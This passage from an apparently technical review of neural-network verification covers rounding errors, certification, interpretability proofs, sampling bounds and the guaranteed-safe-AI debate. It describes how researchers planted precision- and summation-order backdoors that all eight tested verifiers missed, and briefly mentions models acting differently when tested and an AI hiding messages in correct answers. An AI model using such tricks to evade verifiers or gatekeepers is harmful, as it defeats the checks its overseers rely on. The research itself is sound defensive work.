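Enlarging the region would not necessarily help, because the property may not hold throughout the larger region. When ε rose from 0.001 to 0.005 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the share of cases with certified top-1 stability fell from 70.2% to 9.6%. The share that withstood attack also fell, from 72.7% to 24.6%. In most cases, the most attended token changed somewhere in the larger region, so no tighter bound could have certified stability.

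Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried a region built from five equal-length paraphrases of a sentence. It contains the paraphrases and every blend of them, and extends up to 3,500 times as far as their usual ball. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, they certified top-1 stability for 43% to 57% of cases in one head and 0% to 57% in the other. However, running the model on the five paraphrases would check them directly, and the blends do not correspond to any text.

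For a single head, Ataei gives an exact method for lists of word substitutions. If each of 20 words has 10 alternatives, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. But each score depends on only two tokens, so the program computes only about 2,000 scores. Once it has fixed the query's word, it can again treat the other words separately. This works for a head in the first layer, which reads each word's vector directly. In later layers, every token's vector can depend on many words, so the program can no longer choose the vectors independently.

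## Do rounding errors undermine the guarantees?

Rounding errors rarely change the answer of a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic, but most verifiers cannot rule out that they do. These verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain every output of the real-number network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, but in general it gives only theoretical soundness.

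### The program that runs

Unlike with real numbers, the order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. A program that works from left to right therefore computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 as 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both results are 1.

Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. *TAO* (2025) lists variation in scheduling as one reason a deployed network's outputs may not be exactly reproducible.

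Rounding can change what kind of function a network computes. In real arithmetic, a network without activation functions can compute only linear functions. Hwang and colleagues prove that their theorem about exact interval bounds holds for floating-point networks even without activation functions, so such networks can represent any rounded function. The theorem assumes that the program adds from left to right.

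### How large the errors can get

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that a single rounding normally causes. It is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in 32-bit arithmetic. It is much larger in two 16-bit formats, at 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) in float16 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bfloat16.

When a program computes a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, each product goes through at most n roundings, one for the multiplication and up to n − 1 for the additions. Each rounding multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The standard bound on the total error is

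γₙ(|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|), with γₙ = nu/(1 − nu) ≈ nu for small nu.

The rounding error in a sum of n products is at most γₙ = nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the unit roundoff. With 32-bit accumulation and n = 10,000, γₙ is about 0.0006. With bfloat16 accumulation, nu reaches 1 at n = 256 and the formula breaks down. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses the constant (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is valid for every n, but at n = 256 it equals 1.7. The bound is then vacuous because it allows an error larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Even GPT-2 small exceeds this length, since it adds up 768 products at a time.

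Rounding errors can be large. If a program adds 1,000 ones in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because the next bfloat16 number is 258 and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Connolly (2021) calls this stagnation in *Stochastic Rounding*.

More often, the errors partly cancel. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) proves that if rounding errors are independent and average zero, a constant of about λ√n·u can replace γₙ. For a sum of n products, the resulting bound fails with probability at most about 2n·e^(−λ²/2). For 32-bit accumulation with n = 10,000 and λ = 6, the constant falls from 0.0006 to 0.00004, and the bound holds with probability above 99.9%. For bfloat16 with n = 256 and λ = 5, the paper's full formula gives a constant of 0.37 with probability 99.8%, so the bound is no longer vacuous.

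The sum of ones violates these assumptions, because every error after 256 has the same sign. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes a later version of the bound that always holds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average to zero. The bound is still a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding. Robustness proofs also have to cover an attacker who chooses the input, and perhaps the weights, so that the errors add up.

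### False certificates

Murray tested whether rounding can invalidate the certificates of a verifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code is formally proved correct. The verifier certifies an image if every margin exceeds Lε, where L limits how quickly a margin can change and ε is the straight-line distance that the image may move. L is usually larger than necessary, and this slack might absorb the rounding errors.

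Rounding errors don't always undermine the guarantees. Murray found certified inputs for which the 32-bit network gave a different label within the certified distance, but only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In float16, such cases occurred at ε between 0.0004 and 0.009. For ordinary test images and the usual ε of 0.14 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates on three naturally trained 32-bit networks.

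Murray then changed the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the network almost unchanged. But 32-bit numbers just below a million are 0.06 apart, so the rounding errors become much larger. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within ε that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images.

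Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a digit classifier. One used a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to detect the arithmetic precision. With this backdoor, the network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another backdoor detected the order of additions. With the same software on a GPU, accuracy was 0.11% when the network processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

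All eight verifiers in the study missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order backdoors. The 32-bit version of that order backdoor adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In this order every step is exact, so interval arithmetic returns exactly 512. If a program starts with 2²⁴ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which is outside the verifier's interval. None of the eight deployment environments in the study triggered this backdoor, but a guarantee for all environments would have to cover it.

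Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues suspect that, when the order is unknown, finding the order that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. The standard error bound avoids this search because it holds for every order. For the 514 terms in this backdoor, it allows an error of about 514 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 1,028, so the output could be between −516 and 1,540, a range that includes 0.

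### What it costs to include rounding

Murray uses this kind of bound in a new verifier, which requires each margin to exceed Lε plus an allowance for rounding. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. For the last column, the verifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to get a tighter allowance.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
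|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The loss was largest on CIFAR-10 because the rounding allowance grows with the size of the whole input, while Lε grows only with the size of the perturbation. On average, the allowance was slightly larger than Lε. A network with the same architecture that classifies handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point. The verifier certified no inputs in float16.

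Certification takes a few milliseconds per input. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

Accounting for rounding can weaken bound propagation even more. GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, has a mode that includes 32-bit rounding. In Murray's tests, this mode certified almost nothing on four of five networks. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any certificates when rounding was included.

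The verifier PyRAT controls rounding on a CPU but not on a GPU, because PyTorch, the library it uses there, doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. For the competition, PyRAT's team chose a machine without a GPU in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026, so some of its 2026 proofs may lack this protection.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presented JET, a solver that controls rounding on GPUs too. Tsao and Talbot tested it on nine of the SAT ReLU problems, with a five-minute limit for each. JET made no mistakes, but it did not prove any of the properties. It found counterexamples to two and timed out on the other seven. PyRAT's rounding-safe version solved one problem. Its GPU version solved the same problem but also reported proofs of the two properties that JET had refuted. With its counterexample search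 switched off, α,β-CROWN reported false proofs of the same two properties, one of them only when running without a GPU.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but they don't trace them to particular operations. SAT ReLU is also unusually sensitive to tiny errors, which can hide a counterexample because every input in it must be exactly 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in 2025 with its competition settings.

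Another option is to change how the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step. Additions are then exact in any order unless a total becomes too large to store, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more of the proofs they contradicted were scored as incorrect. Incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, while α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

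A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. If the smallest margin in a region is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the network is robust there. But under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input with that margin counts as a counterexample, and a team that proved robustness is penalised.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. There are then three possible outcomes:

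- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any team that reported a proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the team gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against anyone else's proof.
- If the output misses by more, the answer is wrong.

This makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. The rule also leaves the proofs unchecked. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually, though those proofs would also have to account for rounding to cover the deployed program.

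### Rounding compared with relaxation

On small 32-bit networks, rounding is usually a far smaller problem than loose relaxations. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, for example, the effect of looser intermediate bounds on CROWN's output bounds was millions of times larger than that of rounding. A proof that ignores rounding is therefore strong evidence about an ordinary 32-bit network, but it does not guarantee how the program will behave when it runs.

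At lower precision, rounding errors can be as large as the perturbations that verifiers study. Storing an image in bfloat16 can change a pixel value that lies between 0.5 and 1 by almost 0.002, which is more than the average perturbation that CROWN could certify on the seven-layer photo classifier.

Worst-case rounding bounds also grow quickly with width, even at 32 bits. In Murray's formula, the new error from a layer is at most about n × u × s times the length of its input vector, where n is the layer's width, u is the unit roundoff and s is the most that |W| can stretch a vector. For a random orthogonal layer, s is about √(2n/π), so the bound is 0.1% of the input's length for 768 neurons, 5% for 10,000 and 150% for 100,000. Actual errors would probably be far smaller, because most of them would cancel.

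A verifier could use a much smaller allowance if the order of additions were known. If a program adds 100,000 products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 17 additions. The allowance for the widest layer would fall from 150% to about 0.03%, but the proof would cover only programs that add in this way.

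## What can be guaranteed without bounding the whole model?

Some guarantees about a language model need no bounds on its internal computation. One can sample its answers and count failures, put a small verified program in front of it, or check each answer before anyone uses it. Most of these methods work for models of any size, but they prove narrower claims than "this model is safe", which is hard to prove partly because it is hard to state.

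### What would perfectly tight bounds prove?

Suppose a verifier could compute the exact range of every output of a frontier model over any set of inputs. To prove that the model never gives harmful advice, we would still have to choose the inputs and define harm in terms of the outputs.

The regions in the previous sections are small boxes or balls around one input, but a safety claim covers all plausible prompts, including long conversations. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Exact bounds could cover them all at once, but the property would probably fail for some prompt in so large a set, and a perfect verifier would then report a counterexample. Dalrymple, Skalse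 and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and softmax never makes a probability exactly zero. Unless the sampling code discards unlikely tokens, the model can therefore produce any text, so a guarantee that it never writes a particular sentence would be false. A realistic specification has to limit the probability of that sentence instead.

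Harm is even harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this needs a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises against it. Perfect bounds would settle claims with a precise numerical form, such as whether small changes to the embeddings can change the most likely next token, but they would not define terms like harm.

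### Proofs that use the model's mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network, to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, so they could also check every one.

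The models solve the task with a head that attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Because attention computes a weighted average, a proof does not have to consider every mixture of numbers. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. This reduces the number of cases from on the order of 64⁴ to 64³. Shorter proofs also simplify the model's matrices.

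| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Fewer cases, parts bounded separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Part of the model simplified, crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut saves a factor of 4 million and loses less than five percentage points, while the next saves only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

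The correction for shared variables addresses the dependency problem. A program can bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) quickly by minimising the two parts separately, but it may use a different y in each. If f is y and g is −y on [0, 1], this gives a lower bound of −1, although the sum is always zero. Before minimising, Gross and colleagues add the average of g over z to f and subtract it from g, so that the terms in y can cancel.

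Wrapping also affects these proofs. The matrix that determines the attention scores has one component about 620 times larger than the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. Multiplying the matrices first avoids this, but requires the computation that a short proof was meant to avoid. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. If they are right, understanding the main mechanism is not enough for a short proof, because the proof must also bound everything the explanation leaves out.

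*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups to this work and recommends the method for grading explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses neural network verifiers to find a small part of a vision model that provably agrees with the whole model over a continuous region. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both kinds of proof still work only on small models.

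*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied verification to replacement networks, which interpretability researchers often train for larger models. A replacement network imitates one part of a language model using a few active features, which people can label. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far these imitations can differ from GPT-2 on paraphrased inputs, one layer at a time. The bounds grew in later layers, and attacks also found larger gaps there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Training the replacement for verification reduced the certified gap by about 90% at one layer, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed among the most active.

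These guarantees also depend on the choice of regions. Verifiers could not carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer from the internal values of perturbed inputs. A paraphrase they did not run through the model may fall outside these regions.

One response to compounding errors is to estimate a network's average behaviour instead of bounding its worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this from the weights alone. For wide networks at the start of training, this takes less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. However, the estimate's error on a particular network has no guaranteed limit, and training could create the structure that the method assumes is absent.

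### Counting failures

Sampling gives a guarantee of a different kind, which holds with a stated confidence. If n independent answers to a prompt include no harmful one, the standard Clopper–Pearson method puts the probability of harm below

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

with confidence of at least 1 − α. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, tried this with 95% confidence and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the upper limit was usually 26%, which is what the formula gives for 12 harmless answers. To get below one in a million, one would need about 3.7 million harmless answers to that one prompt.

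The formula does not depend on the model's size, but the limit applies only to the distribution the answers came from. It does not cover a different prompt that a user might choose, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Nazeri and colleagues also compute a guaranteed lower limit on the probability that a model produces harmful text. They treat all possible answers as a tree, in which each branch adds a token with a known probability, and search it for harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers they find cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses many. In their tests on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, the largest such limit was about 10⁻⁶, while the upper limits from sampling ranged from 4% to 28%. The true value could be anywhere in between. A lower limit can prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that failures are rare. In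 several tests, "harmful" meant containing a term from a short list, so the guarantee in those tests covers only the listed terms.

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to prove robustness. A 2019 version by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the input moves a distance r, that probability is still at least Φ(a − r/σ), so the label cannot change while r is below σa. With σ = 0.25 and a winning probability of 99%, the safe radius is 0.58.

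This works for any network one can run, however loose its bounds would be. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, objects that the guarantee is only probabilistic, since the winning probability is estimated from samples. The extra computation and lost accuracy may matter more. The guarantee covers the noisy vote rather than the original network, so every answer takes many runs, and the network must still work on noisy inputs.

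The radius also grows very slowly with more samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the largest box inside a ball of that radius allows each value to change by 0.0025, less than one brightness level. For a language model, smoothing could show that an answer is stable under small changes to the embeddings, but not that the answer is safe.

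### Small filters and simpler models

A small filter that screens prompts is much easier to bound than the model behind it. Thapliyal studied one that reads tokens in sequence and updates a state,

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ,

where uₜ is the embedding of token t. If the absolute values in every row of A add up to less than 1, each step shrinks the box around the state before the next token widens it. Its width then stays limited however long the prompt is. Training with a penalty for breaking this condition raised the share of online comments with a certified label from 41% to 59%.

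Thapliyal overlooks wrapping in calling these boxes exact and the condition the precise threshold for certification. If A rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step, the true set shrinks to 12% of its original size in 20 steps, while the boxes grow 124-fold. Because this filter is linear, a program could instead find the exact range by multiplying out each token's effect on the final score before taking absolute values.

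The theorem also covers only this simple filter. Thapliyal's jailbreak detector is a different network with 54,049 parameters. It reads token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model, without running the rest of that model. Logistic regression on the averaged embeddings detected harmful prompts at least as well. The regression is also easier to certify than the paper suggests, because if each embedding entry can change by at most δ, the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights.

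A certified filter gives the same verdict throughout a region. The verdict may still be wrong, and a harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer.

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, which is simpler to analyse. It has a finite number of states and a table of weighted transitions for each token, and established algorithms can check its properties. They rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, then approximate that network with an automaton. The approximation starts from a matrix whose rows and columns represent all strings up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, this matrix already has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

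They also provide a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of an automaton. If the total difference between the two distributions is at most 0.01, the model could still have a 0.5% probability of giving a harmful answer that the automaton never gives. A proof about the automaton would therefore give little assurance about rare failures in the model.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

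Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems, and propose building systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

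The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A policy proved safe for n steps under that model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37%, so small uncertainties compound here too.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Formal verification of the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software proved that certain bugs could not make the program fail, but it proved nothing about parachutes, faulty transistors or the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson also argues that structural engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees, which weakens the comparison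 with bridges.

Dickson's hardest case is a machine that provably cannot make harmful DNA. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann, in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), answers that the model has to be sound, not exact. For example, one could reject every virus with a protein that might let it enter a human cell. This rule is like a loose enclosure, because it would also block some useful gene therapies. The example is weaker than Ammann suggests, because someone still has to prove which proteins allow entry, and Dickson mentions sequences that could do harm in other ways, such as gene editing. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends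 a simpler specification that allows only sequences on an approved list. The machine then needs no model of the human body, but someone must decide what goes on the list.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, objects that its advocates discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains but justify the work's importance by saying that advanced AI in general needs guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea of useful sound approximations for such systems "risible". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety.

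The two sides agree on more than their tone implies. Ammann doubts that the approach can produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for uses such as electrical grids and supply chains. Omohundro accepts that bounding transformers is unlikely to be practical. The two sides still disagree about how much of the work we want from advanced AI has a specification that a machine can check.

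### Checking each answer

For work that has a specification, Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper. The AI must supply a solution and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution can have any effect. This is a posteriori checking, as in Rump's work on linear systems, where nobody needs to trust the method that produced the approximate answer. The checker does not depend on how many parameters the AI has.

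A correct answer could still carry a hidden message if the AI can choose among many correct answers. Ammann therefore suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Lean checks every step, so the result can be trusted without bounding Claude's outputs. This is the strongest support so far for the fifth prediction, which favoured checking afterwards over propagating ranges. Such checking applies only where a proof can establish that an answer is acceptable.

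### What AI-written software proofs change

Ordinary software is the most important such area so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. They show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

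Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought major help against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence. The software results show that the labour of writing proofs is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024. They are not evidence against Dickson's point about specifications, because "does not crash" was already easy to specify.

They also show that a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself prevent a proof. There are about 2^(5 × 10⁸) possible 64-megabyte files, far too many to test. A proof can still cover all of them, for example by showing that a loop never reads past the end of its buffer, whatever the file contains. Programmers usually write code with such rules in mind, but training gives a network no comparable list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an analysis can find one real pathway behind a behaviour while missing others.

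Verification methods carry over most directly to the ordinary software around a model, including a gatekeeper or the program that isolates an AI agent from other systems. They could also be used to check the verifiers themselves, including the Python program that applies Murray's rounding theory.

AI could also search for compact proofs about networks. Gross and colleagues devised their 102 proof strategies for a one-layer model largely by hand, and an AI agent could try far more on larger models. The property to be proved would still have to be true and precisely stated, and for a large network, a proof short enough to check may not exist.
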